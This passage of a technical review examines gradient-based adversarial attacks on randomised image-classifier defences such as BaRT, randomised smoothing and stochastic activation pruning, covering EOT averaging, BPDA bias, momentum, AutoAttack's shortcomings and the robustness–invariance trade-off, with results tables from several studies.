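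Noisy gradient estimates would produce the same pattern even if a good perturbation existed. If the mean gradients at two successive steps have cosine c, the estimates from m draws have an expected cosine of roughly

c / (1 + V/(m‖μ‖²))

If c was 0.28, as on the undefended network, a measured value of 0.016 implies that V was more than 600 times ‖μ‖², and that an average of 40 draws pointed about 76 degrees away from the mean gradient. Reducing that angle to 45 degrees would take over 600 draws per step. The calculation is rough because the mean gradient may change direction faster on a defended network and BPDA adds errors. But it shows that we can't tell from the cosines whether a model has no effective perturbation or the attack is too noisy to find one.

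### Bias from BPDA

Sitawarin and colleagues re-evaluated BaRT in 2022 and found a problem that more draws could not fix. Some of the transforms have no usable gradient, so the original attack trained a small network to imitate each transform and differentiated through the imitation. If the resulting gradient is wrong on average by a vector b, the expected squared error of an average over m draws is

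‖b‖² + V/m

where V is now the variance of the substitute gradient. Averaging shrinks only the second term. An attacker who takes a million draws still follows the wrong gradient, only more steadily.

They tested several ways of computing the gradient on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. Every attack took 40 PGD steps and averaged over draws in the same way. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

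| Gradient used for the transforms | Nearly complete BaRT | Differentiable transforms only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| BPDA with trained networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity (ignore the transform) | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where available, BPDA elsewhere | 25.24% | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.06% |

Replacing the BPDA gradients with exact ones wherever possible cut accuracy by 27 points without any extra draws. Even ignoring the transforms on the backward pass worked better than backpropagating through the trained networks.

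Each output pixel of the networks could depend only on input pixels up to about 11 positions away, but BaRT's random crop can remove 50 pixels from an edge and then stretch the rest. Their training used clean images, whereas the attack gave them partly transformed ones. Their errors also multiplied along the sequence. If each substitute preserved 80% of the useful signal, ten in a row would preserve about 11%.

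With stochastic activation pruning, by contrast, a slightly biased but less noisy gradient beat the exact one. The results probably differ because of the size of the bias. Ignoring the pruning changes the gradient little on average, while a poor approximation of a crop can assign the gradient to the wrong part of the image.

These figures are for a reconstruction of BaRT. The original team could not release its code or weights, and the reconstruction left out a few transforms, including a patented one. As the faulty copy of activation pruning showed, such differences can affect the results. Still, the comparison between gradients uses the same defence throughout, so it is good evidence that the original evaluation used a weak attack.

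### A defence with exact gradients

To study noise separately from bias, Sitawarin and colleagues built a new defence using only differentiable transforms. They replaced any rounding with a smooth approximation in the defence itself, so the attacker could compute exact gradients for every draw.

They also tried to make this defence as strong as they could, using an automatic search that trained many versions, attacked each one briefly and adjusted how often and how strongly each transform was applied. The final Imagenette model applied sequences of 14 transforms, chosen from 18 kinds. It averaged its class probabilities over 20 draws and predicted the class with the highest average. As mentioned earlier, ordinary EOT reduced this defence's accuracy only from 89% to 71%, which would make the defence very strong if EOT were close to the best attack.

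### Averaging before or after the loss

EOT maximises the average of the losses, but the model makes its decision from an average of its outputs. The difference is easiest to see in the order of operations:

- average of the losses: (1/m) Σ L(f(x, θᵢ), y)
- loss of the average: L((1/m) Σ f(x, θᵢ), y)

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the model's probability for the true class. Suppose there are two classes and three draws give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. The average probability is 0.60, so the model still classifies the image correctly. But the losses are 0.11, 0.11 and 6.91, and their average of 2.37 makes the attack look more successful than it is, because a single draw would reach that loss only if it gave the true class a probability of 9%. Pushing the third draw from 0.001 to 0.0001 would raise the attack's objective further but hardly change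 the average probability.

Averaging the losses also wastes draws. With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient for one draw equals the gradient of the score gap between the classes, multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. That multiplier is 0.02 when the true class leads by 4 points and 0.98 when it trails by 4. If the true class leads by 4 in nine draws and trails by 4 in a tenth, the tenth draw, on which the attack already succeeds, gets 86% of the weight. If all the draws are equally noisy, their weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of 1.4 draws.

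Averaging the probabilities before computing the loss matches the model's decision rule. It has a drawback, because a draw's probabilities barely change when the model is very confident, whether it is right or wrong. Those draws therefore contribute almost no gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this by averaging the logits, the raw scores before the model converts them to probabilities. They then maximised a linear loss,

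max over j ≠ y of Fⱼ − F_y

where F is the vector of average logits. This is the gap between the best wrong class and the true class. Every draw now has the same weight. The gradient estimate is also unbiased, at least as long as the same wrong class stays in the lead. The attack is no longer climbing exactly the function that the model uses, since the model averages probabilities, but the mismatch costs less than the noise it removes.

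With 10 draws per step and 800 steps, the linear loss left the model with 58.26% accuracy, against 65.06% for cross-entropy on the average probability. Cross-entropy on the average logits did about as well as the linear loss, as expected, because with two classes their gradients have the same signs and the attack uses only signs.

Research on attacking several networks at once also favors averaging logits. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, used averaged logits as their baseline because earlier work had found them better than averaged probabilities or losses. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) made the same choice for the same reason.

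### One order for all the draws

A difference in transform order complicates the comparison between the new losses and ordinary EOT, which left 71.70% after 800 steps. Ordinary EOT applied the transforms in a separate random order for each draw. In all the other attacks on the tuned defence, the draws within a step shared one order but still differed in their other random values, and the attack chose a new order for the next step.

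An appendix to the paper reports that sharing the order alone brought ordinary EOT down from 70.79% to 51.44%. Without momentum, the linear loss got no lower than this, even with the change to the backward pass described in the next subsection. If the runs were of similar length, much of the apparent benefit of the new loss came from sharing the order. Sharing also saves time, because a GPU can apply the same transform to all the draws together.

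Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the gain to lower variance. In their measurements, the variance of the gradient signs, averaged over pixels, fell from 0.97 to 0.94. This small drop halved the ratio of noise to signal. Each sign is +1 or −1, so the variance is 1 minus the squared mean, and the squared mean rose from 0.03 to 0.06.

But this measures only the disagreement among draws that share an order. Ten draws with one order estimate the mean over all orders less accurately than ten draws with separate orders, so by the usual theory, sharing should have made the steps noisier overall. Taking the sign may change the result, since a step that clearly suits one order could achieve more than a step based on an average of ten, but this is a guess that the experiment does not settle.

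### Giving more weight to skip connections

Another way to reduce variance is to change the backward pass. In a residual network, such as a ResNet, each block computes a correction and adds it to its input. The gradient therefore flows back both through the layers that compute the correction and through the skip connection, which passes it on unchanged.

The skip gradient method multiplies the first route by a constant, 0.5 in this attack, at every block. A path through three sets of layers therefore keeps an eighth of its weight, and a path made only of skip connections keeps all of it. The result is no longer the true gradient, so this is another deliberate bias. The method came from research on transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes a perturbation on one network and uses it against another. The idea there is that skip connections carry simple visual features that different networks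 share.

Sitawarin and colleagues reasoned that a random-transform defence is like an infinite collection of networks, where the attacker sees gradients from a few and has to fool others. The skip gradient method made the single-draw gradients agree better and lowered accuracy after 800 steps from 58.26% to 51.68%. Three other techniques from transfer attacks did not help over 800 steps. One of them, a simple form of momentum, improved the attack at 50 steps but weakened it at 800, where accuracy was 65.28%.

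The attack by Xiong and colleagues reduces variance without this bias, though for a fixed set of networks. It computes the average gradient over all of them at a reference image. It then takes several small steps, each using one randomly chosen network k and the gradient

∇Lₖ(current image) − ∇Lₖ(reference image) + average gradient at the reference image

The subtraction cancels any peculiarity of network k that affects its gradient equally at both images. On average over k, the result is the true mean gradient at the current image. A stochastic model has no complete list of networks to average over, so an attacker would have to average over a large sample of draws and reuse the same random values at both images.

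### Momentum

The methods so far use only the gradients from the current step. Momentum also uses those from earlier steps, at no extra cost in gradients. The attack keeps a running total for each pixel, called the velocity, and moves the image by it:

v ← β · v + sign(ĝ)

x ← x + α · v

The constant β, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old gradients fade. If the noise in different steps is independent, the velocity smooths it as well as a plain average of (1 + β)/(1 − β) steps would. That is 19 steps for β = 0.9 and 199 for β = 0.99.

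With one draw per step, the sign for the pixel in the earlier example is right 54% of the time, but its velocity points the right way 64% of the time with β = 0.9 and 87% with β = 0.99. The size of the velocity also helps, because a pixel whose signs keep changing has a small velocity and moves little, whereas plain PGD moves it by the full α at every step.

However, the old gradients come from earlier versions of the image. With a large β, the attack responds slowly when the right direction changes and can overshoot. Sitawarin and colleagues found that results were very sensitive to β and that the best value varied between settings. They therefore used aggregated momentum (AggMo), which keeps several velocities with different values of β and moves the image by their average. They used six velocities, but any number from four upwards gave the same result.

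An attack with momentum still needs to average gradients within each step, because momentum adds up signs. If a pixel's most common gradient sign is the opposite of the sign of its mean gradient, the velocity will grow in the wrong direction.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, also found that adding momentum to the basic iterative attack made perturbations transfer better to other networks. Correcting for gradient variance as well improved transfer further. Several newer gradient methods did no better than that combination.

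### The full attack on Imagenette and CIFAR-10

The full attack combined the linear loss on average logits, the skip gradient method, shared transform orders and aggregated momentum. It reduced accuracy on Imagenette to 6.34%. The table lists this result with those of the partial versions and AutoAttack, all run with a budget of 16/255 against the same tuned defence.

| Attack on the tuned defence (Imagenette) | Accuracy left |
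|---|---|
| None | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack, random mode | 88.62% |
| AutoAttack, standard mode with EOT | 85.46% |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.79% |
| Ordinary EOT with a shared order | 51.44% |
| Linear loss and skip gradient method, no momentum | 51% |
| Aggregated momentum without the new loss | 23% |
| Full attack | 6.34% |

Momentum made the largest difference. Adding it to the linear loss and the skip gradient method lowered accuracy from 51% to 6%. The linear loss still mattered, because the attack with momentum alone lowered accuracy only to 23% and took much longer.

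These figures come from 1,000 test images. Sitawarin and colleagues made each adversarial image once and tested it ten times with fresh random values, so lucky draws do not explain the low accuracy. The result also counters the argument that Raff and colleagues drew from perpendicular steps. For most images, a single perturbation did work against a long random sequence of transforms, although finding it required a less noisy attack.

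Combining the transforms seems mainly to have slowed the attack. When the defence used only one group of transforms, an attack of 200 steps with 20 draws reduced accuracy to at most 8.35%, and to 0% for four of the seven groups. Against the full combination, 200 steps with 20 draws, using the linear loss and the skip gradient method, left accuracy at 59.61%, though the optimisers differed, so the comparison is approximate. The longer attack with momentum reduced accuracy to about the level of the best single group.

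The full attack improved on ordinary EOT by much less on CIFAR-10. A tuned defence had 81.12% accuracy without an attack. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 33.83% under ordinary EOT and 29.91% under the full attack. Perhaps the gradients on these small images were less noisy, so ordinary EOT was already close to the best possible attack. Both attacks may also have fallen short in the same way. Either way, the size of the improvement on Imagenette does not carry over to every randomised defence.

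*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) later misread the CIFAR-10 figure, citing 29% robustness against a customised attack as evidence that BaRT remained robust. The figure belongs to the tuned defence, which uses different transforms and settings. It is also an upper bound on robustness, and is well below the 45% to 47% of adversarially trained deterministic models in the same experiments.

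### Why AutoAttack did so badly

AutoAttack's weak results are more surprising, because its designers had tested it on stochastic models. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a gradient attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square, a random search that needs no gradients. For stochastic models, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, averaged 20 gradients per step and left out FAB. FAB stops close to the boundary between classes, where a slightly different random draw can undo the misclassification.

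In all nine cases tested, AutoAttack produced lower accuracy than the defences' designers had reported, and the paper concluded that it was suitable for randomised defences. The evidence was thin because six of the nine cases were versions of one model, and randomness affected that model so little that the paper attacked a version without averaging and reused the adversarial images.

Part of the reason is that AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image the first time the model misclassifies it, which may be due to a lucky random draw. Sitawarin and colleagues measured 77.34% accuracy when they counted an image as an error if the model misclassified it even once during the standard attack, and 85.46% when they tested the final images on fresh random draws.

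The random mode uses only the two PGD versions, with 20 draws per gradient. Accuracy under this attack was 83.83% by the lenient count and 88.62% on fresh draws. The model's accuracy without any attack was 89.04%. This figure and the fresh-draw figure each have a margin of error of about half a point, so the random mode had no measurable effect on fresh draws.

Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, though. Even the lenient count of 77.34% is higher than the 70.79% that remained after ordinary EOT, measured on fresh draws. AutoAttack failed to find even one misclassification on many images that a longer attack could cause the model to misclassify. Each of AutoAttack's gradient attacks takes 100 steps by default, far fewer than the 1,000 or more that the full attack needed. Noise can also make the rule for shortening those steps work incorrectly.

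The stopping problem persisted. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traced it to particular lines in the public code of the random mode and reported that testing each candidate 20 times lowered measured accuracy by about 10 points on some purification defences.

AutoAttack users may not notice that they have chosen the wrong mode. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, report that AutoAttack gives only an easily missed warning when the model is stochastic. They built a model that picks one of three networks at random, each behind a component that masks gradients. The model kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's random mode plus the Square attack, but only 18.2% when they made the perturbations using the networks without that component.

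In the same experiments, AutoAttack worked well against three adversarially trained networks of different designs without the masking component. It left 29% to 47% accuracy, depending on how the networks were trained, while plain PGD without averaging left about 65%. Twenty draws almost always include all three networks, so the averaged gradient reflects all of them. With sequences of 14 random transforms, twenty draws may not cover the full range of possible sequences.

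### Adversarial training with a slow attack

The noise also makes it harder to improve the defence with adversarial training, which needs a new attack each time a training image is used and so depends on fast attacks. At 1,000 steps with 10 draws each, every attack would need 10,000 gradients, compared with about 10 for a deterministic model.

That required too much computation for Sitawarin and colleagues, so they trained with 50 steps of their own attack. On Imagenette, accuracy under the full attack rose only from 6.34% to 8.68%, while deterministic models with adversarial training reached 33% to 37%. The gain was probably small because 50 steps produced weak examples. Without momentum, 50 steps of the linear loss and the skip gradient method had left the tuned defence with about 80% accuracy, so the model would already have classified most such images correctly.

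On CIFAR-10 the same training raised accuracy from 29.91% to 41.30%. This fits the smaller gap between attacks on CIFAR-10, where a short attack probably comes closer to the strongest one. The two deterministic models still did better, at 45.30% and 46.89%, with about the same accuracy on clean images. The real difference may be larger, because accuracy under attack is usually closer to true robustness for deterministic models.

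## 2022: when averaging is needed and when small steps suffice

By 2022 most evaluators assumed that an attack on a stochastic model had to average its gradients. Athalye and colleagues had written that attackers need to estimate the gradient of the stochastic function. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* criticised the designers of a defence that drops random pixels for testing it without EOT. Gao, Shumailov, Fawaz and Papernot pointed out in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that these evaluations lacked an obvious control, because they did not test whether plain PGD would also break the defences that EOT broke.

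### Five attacks repeated with one draw per step

Gao and colleagues first attacked the random-rotation defence on 1,000 ImageNet images, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and 50 gradients per image. Ten steps with five draws each and 50 steps with one draw each both succeeded on every image. When the attack had to make the model predict a particular class, both succeeded 99.0% of the time.

They then took the published code for five earlier attacks, set the number of draws to one, and otherwise changed only settings such as the number of steps and the step size.

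| Defence | Original attack (steps × draws) | Success | One-draw attack (steps) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo et al.) | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie et al.) | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (Dhillon et al.) | 500 × 10 = 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation (Xiao et al.) | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
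| Statistical detection (Roth et al.) | 100 × 40 = 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The first three rows show that these attacks did not need averaging, but they don't establish that it wasted 29 gradients out of 30, because the original attackers had not tried to use as few as possible. Perhaps 20 steps of 10 draws would also have defeated random resizing. Only the rotation test and the last row compare the two methods at the same total number of gradients. The methods tied in the rotation test, and the one-draw attack did slightly worse in the last row, though Gao and colleagues did not tune its step size further.

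The second-to-last defence, discontinuous activation, keeps only the largest values in each layer. The model is deterministic, and the attacker adds noise to estimate a slope where the network has no useful gradient. According to the appendix, the figure of 1,000 draws is a simplification. The original code used 100 draws per step at first, 1,000 from step 20 and 20,000 from step 40, or about 1.2 million gradients over 100 steps. The saving was therefore 2.5-fold by the simplified count and about 30-fold by the original code's count. The last defence, statistical detection, adds noise to an image to check whether its classification is suspiciously stable, so the attack has to both fool the classifier and pass this check.

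The pruning row probably says little about the real defence, because Gao and colleagues used the attackers' code, which contained the weakened copy.

### How small steps average the noise

When PGD's steps are short, the image hardly changes between draws, so the sum of many single-draw steps resembles one long step along an average over those draws. Gao and colleagues call this an "implicit expectation across iterations".

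The one-pixel example from 2017–2018 shows how close the resemblance can be. The pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can compute up to 1,000 gradients.

- **1,000 steps of one draw.** Each sign is right 54% of the time. The pixel drifts about 80 step lengths in the right direction, with a random spread of about 32.
- **100 steps of ten draws.** Each sign is right 62% of the time. The pixel drifts about 25 step lengths, with a spread of about 10.

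The ratio of drift to random wandering is about 2.5 either way. The ten-draw attack needs steps about 3.2 times as long (√10) to cover the same distance, but its path is no more reliable. As long as each average is still mostly noise, the ratio is roughly

0.08 × √(k × m)

so only the total number of gradients matters, as in the noise term of the convergence bound. If the attack moved the pixel in proportion to the gradient instead of its sign, the ratio would be 0.1 × √1,000, or 3.2, for every split. Taking the sign therefore costs about a fifth of the ratio.

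Gao and colleagues found that plain PGD did best with small steps and EOT with larger ones. Against discontinuous activation, one draw with a small step and many draws with a larger step lowered accuracy almost identically for the same total number of gradients.

Small steps cannot explain every row of the table. The one-draw attack on random resizing kept the original step size of 0.1, but the budget was only 8/255, or about 0.03. If both figures use the same pixel scale, each step sends every pixel to one of its two limits and erases the effect of earlier steps, so noise cannot average out across steps. In that case, the attack must have worked because a single draw already gave a good enough gradient. This fits the other half of Gao and colleagues' argument, that most of these defences were not very random.

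### What breaks the equality in a real network

The pixel calculation assumes that the gradient distribution stays fixed and that the projection never clips the pixel. With clipping, averaging works better unless the single-draw attack takes shorter steps. In the earlier calculation with steps of 2 levels, averaging ten draws raised the pixel's average shift from 2.1 to 5.2 levels. Cutting the single-draw steps to half a level has the same effect.

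The gradient also changes as the image moves. A thousand short steps add up gradients from a thousand slightly different images, and the early ones may no longer point in a useful direction. Averaging several draws within a step avoids this because they all use the same image. But for the same total number of draws, an attack that averages ten per step updates its direction only a tenth as often, so on a sharply curved loss, taking more steps can help more than reducing the noise in each gradient.

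Lopsided noise can break the equality completely. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives a case like the earlier pixel with a misleading majority sign, in which single-draw sign steps drift the wrong way at any fixed step size. This problem does not arise for the pixel in the equality example because its noise is normal.

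Research on training networks gives a rough rule for how many draws to average. Training also uses noisy gradients, but there the noise comes from the choice of training examples. According to *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), averaging more examples speeds up training almost in proportion until the noise in the average is about as large as the gradient itself. Beyond that, it mostly wastes computation. In the notation for attacks, that point is m ≈ V/‖μ‖². *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (2022) restates the rule as two formulas. With N for the critical number of draws, they become

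steps needed ∝ 1 + N/m

gradients needed ∝ 1 + m/N

If N is 100, as for an image made of pixels like the one above, averaging ten draws per step takes 9% more gradients than using one draw, but about a ninth as many steps. A hundred draws per step take twice as many gradients and about a fiftieth as many steps. Averaging therefore helps an attacker who can compute draws in parallel, even when plain PGD would eventually succeed. The formulas assume ordinary gradient steps of the best length, without taking the gradient's sign or limiting the perturbation to a budget, so they are only a starting point for PGD.

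### Where averaging did help

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of randomness to find out when averaging helps. They began with one of BaRT's transforms, which adds several kinds of random noise. Attacks with ten steps of ten draws each and with 100 steps of one draw each both reached the target class on nearly all images, so there was little room for EOT to improve the results.

To raise the noise further, they used randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, and increased the standard deviation σ of that noise, measured on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They attacked ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained on such noise, using 500 copies for each vote, and tried several step sizes for each combination of steps and draws.

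At σ = 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for enough steps. At σ = 0.5, EOT did better with the same number of gradients. In targeted attacks, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time, against 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. With 1,000 test images, this 5.5-point gap is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real.

The comparison may still exaggerate the benefit of averaging. Gao and colleagues tried no step smaller than half a level. In the pixel example, single-draw steps of that length still waste about a third of the budget, so the one-draw attack might have improved with shorter steps. Both attacks also failed on most images, and a longer run could change which one does better. Gao and colleagues note that targeted attacks are more likely to benefit from averaging, because reaching one particular class requires a more precise direction than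 reaching any wrong class.

### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

More noise makes an attack harder but also makes the model worse at classifying ordinary images. Designers usually respond by training the model on randomly transformed images until it tolerates the transforms. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence. They call a model invariant if it gives the same prediction with and without the random transform. If a model is perfectly invariant, the transform never changes its predictions and therefore gives no protection against attacks.

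They illustrate this with images reduced to a single number x. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common, and x follows a normal distribution with variance 1 around the class value. The best classifier returns the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance 1 before classification, which at first pushes many inputs across the boundary. Training then moves the boundary from 0 to 1 to correct for the shift. The model takes a majority vote over many draws, and because the noise is symmetric around the new boundary, the vote is again the sign of x and the defence no longer has any effect.

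The first two columns of figures below come from the appendix, where the budget is ε = 1. The last three follow from the appendix's formulas and show robust accuracy as a share of all inputs.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Still correct, out of those correct before (ε = 1) | Out of all inputs, ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 59.4% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 30.9% |
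| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 60.9% | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Noise added, boundary moved | 76.0% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| Boundary moved, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 30.9% |

Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting, robust accuracy strictly falls as the model becomes more invariant. But they calculate robust accuracy as a share of the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. At ε = 1, the model still classifies 50% of all inputs correctly after the attack in every row, so the noise protects no extra inputs on average. It only makes the model misclassify more inputs before the attack, which shrinks the denominator.

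With the smaller budget, the noise lowers robust accuracy, and training restores it. The noise helps with the larger budget because the attacker can push most inputs across the undefended boundary, and random errors sometimes put them back on the correct side. The trade-off in the theorem therefore depends partly on the choice of definition.

The example also leaves out noisy gradients. It has one dimension and two classes, so the attacker always knows which way to move the input. The theorem describes how randomness affects a model when the attacker already has the best perturbation, so it doesn't cover how hard that perturbation is to find.

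### How far does the trade-off extend?

A result about randomised smoothing points the other way for more complicated models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, agree about the simplest case, since they prove that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged. For a general network, they prove that no perturbation smaller than

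R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can change the vote. Here p_A is the probability that the network chooses the leading class on a noisy copy, p_B is the probability for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R limits the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line length of the perturbation.

With two classes and σ = 0.5, a network that gives the same label to 90% of noisy copies of an input has a certified radius of 0.64. At 99%, the radius is 1.16. Greater tolerance of the noise therefore gives a stronger guarantee, so invariance to random noise and robustness do not always conflict. This doesn't contradict the experiments of Gao and colleagues, whose perturbations were much larger. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 colour image allows an ℓ2 length of about 12.

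The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence about real networks. On Imagenette, Gao and colleagues defended a network with up to six BaRT transforms, then attacked it before and after fine-tuning it on transformed images. The attack used 200 PGD steps, with one random draw per step and an automatic step size. Fine-tuning raised accuracy above 90%, and the attack then succeeded nearly every time. Most of the protection was lost before accuracy recovered, so stopping the fine-tuning early would not have kept both protection and accuracy.

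They also tested randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a targeted attack of 100 steps and 20 draws per step, at a budget of 8/255.

| Noise level σ | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 23.4% | 14.7% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 83.6% | 77.9% | 71.1% | 56.7% |
| Attack success before | 52.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success after | 63.1% | 29.5% | 18.1% | 12.3% |

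With ten classes, an accuracy of 10.1% is no better than guessing. The attack failed on that model because the noise had hidden the image, which also left the model too inaccurate to deploy. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the apparent robustness to errors that the defence introduces.

After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded more often at every noise level, as expected from the trade-off. Some protection remained at σ = 1, where the attack still reached its target on only 12.3% of images, but the model's accuracy was also much lower. Some of that resistance may be due to the limits of the attack, which used 2,000 gradients and one step size.

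Fine-tuning may also make the attacker's gradients less noisy. Gao and colleagues found that attacks on networks trained with stronger noise produced smoother perturbations, even without averaging. They suggested that training a network to ignore the noise smooths its gradient. If so, the training that restores accuracy also reduces the need for EOT.

Lucas and colleagues separated the effect of randomness from the effect of voting. They made randomised smoothing deterministic by fixing its random seed, so it used the same noisy copies for every prediction. Under PGD, the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once each vote used five or more copies. They attribute the robustness to combining predictions from around the original image. This supports the view that fresh randomness adds little against a white-box attacker. But it also means that a model can stay robust after losing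 its randomness, which cannot happen in the one-dimensional example.

The trade-off may be weaker against black-box attackers, who see only the model's outputs. *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) tested defences that randomly alter how a vision transformer, a type of image network, processes patches of the image. Fine-tuning improved the balance between accuracy and robustness. A black-box attacker has to infer a direction from noisy outputs, and the model can become more accurate without making those outputs much more informative. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues also accept that randomness makes black-box attacks harder in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a later summary of their work. But they found no evidence that random pre-processing works against white-box attackers, except when smoothing is used to certify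 predictions.

### How evaluators use the finding

Gao and colleagues recommend tuning a standard attack before adding EOT, but state that their results do not rule out EOT for stronger evaluations. Some later papers have interpreted these results more broadly.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, proposed ROSS, a method for detecting images unlike those a network was trained on. It adds noise with σ = 0.1 to 25 copies of an image, scores each copy with an existing detector, and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. In their main evaluation, they ran 40 PGD steps against the existing detector's score, without ROSS's noise. They justified this partly by citing Gao and colleagues for the claim that EOT has no advantage unless σ is at least 0.5.

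That threshold is Gao and colleagues' own interpretation. Their ImageNet comparison covered only σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, and the point at which averaging starts to help also depends on the network and the attack. More importantly, they always kept the defence inside the attack, even when they used one draw per step. Attacking the undefended score is a different shortcut, closer to ignoring the pruning in stochastic activation pruning.

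Stoica and colleagues tested an EOT attack on the full ROSS score, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than plain PGD on the base score. The detector's AUROC, which measures how well it separates familiar from unfamiliar images, was about 3 points higher under EOT. The two attacks differed in both the averaging and the score they targeted, so the averaging may not explain the gap. One possible cause is the median, whose gradient comes only from the middle copy when the number of copies is odd, so five copies may give a gradient about as noisy as one. Stoica and colleagues were still right to report the stronger of the two attacks.

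Other evaluations give mixed results. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EOT no stronger than standard PGD against its own randomised defence. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), perturbations made with five draws per step fooled other defended models much more often than those made with one. Ten draws helped only slightly more and took much longer, because the GPU lacked the memory to compute them in parallel. Neither result shows how best to divide a fixed number of gradients between steps and draws per step, since the extra draws also increased the total.

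Many evaluators use EOT by default. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, built a network of simulated oscillators that start in random states. They reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack's random mode with 20 draws per step, and also ran PGD for up to 100 steps with five draws per step. That PGD attack computes at most 500 gradients per restart, whereas the one-draw attacks on the last two defences in the 2022 table needed 4,000 and 40,000. A long run with one draw per step and a small step size would be a useful additional test and needs no new attack code.

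## 2022: how far more attack samples can close the gap

Averaging within a step and taking many small steps both bring an attack closer to the mean gradient. In 2022, Däubener and Fischer studied how much an attacker gains from this. They concluded that more draws strengthen an attack, but that even unlimited draws can't fully remove the effect of randomness, because the model predicts with new random values. Their geometric account of this mismatch explains much about stochastic models. But the claim about unlimited draws is weaker than it looks, because their own algebra suggests that a deterministic model could share most of the remaining protection.

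### Two sets of draws, two boundaries

The attacker computes a perturbation δ using one set of random draws, and the model classifies the perturbed image using another. Each set has its own average scores and therefore its own decision boundary, the surface where the true class and a wrong class score equally. The shortest path to the attacker's boundary usually differs from the shortest path to the model's. A perturbation that just crosses the attacker's boundary may stop short of the model's boundary or move away from it.

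For a classifier whose scores are linear in the pixel values, the condition for failure is exact. Call the true class's lead over a wrong class the margin, and let g be the direction in which the margin shrinks fastest, both measured on the inference draws. If α is the angle between δ and g, the perturbation lowers the margin by ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos α. The attack therefore fails if, for every wrong class,

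‖δ‖ < margin / (‖g‖ · cos α)

If the cosine is zero or negative, no perturbation of any length in that direction can reach that class. The result assumes that the model classifies the original image correctly on both sets of draws.

Suppose the margin is 1 and the gradient norm ‖g‖ is 2. The boundary is 0.5 away along the attack's path if the cosine is 1, and 1.0 away if the cosine is 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.7 therefore succeeds in the first case and fails in the second.

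Real networks are not linear, so Däubener and Fischer also give a condition for smooth ones, in which the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The attack is then certain to fail if

‖δ‖ < margin / (‖g‖ · cos α + (L/2) · ‖δ‖)

The extra term allows for the worst case, in which the gradient turns towards the attack as the image moves. An attack that violates this condition may still fail. (L has to limit the gradient of the margin. The paper defines it for each class score separately, in which case the margin's gradient can change twice as fast and L/2 should be L.)

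This guarantee is very loose. Däubener and Fischer smoothed one network with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1, which ensures that L is at most 20. With L = 20, a margin of 1, a gradient norm of 2 and a cosine of 0.5, the guarantee covers perturbations only up to length 0.27, while the linear formula gives 1.0. They checked both conditions on 100 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. As the budget grew, the share of images that met the smooth condition approached zero. The linear condition provides no guarantee for a network, but it predicted the measured accuracy well for short perturbations.

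### One to 1,000 attack draws

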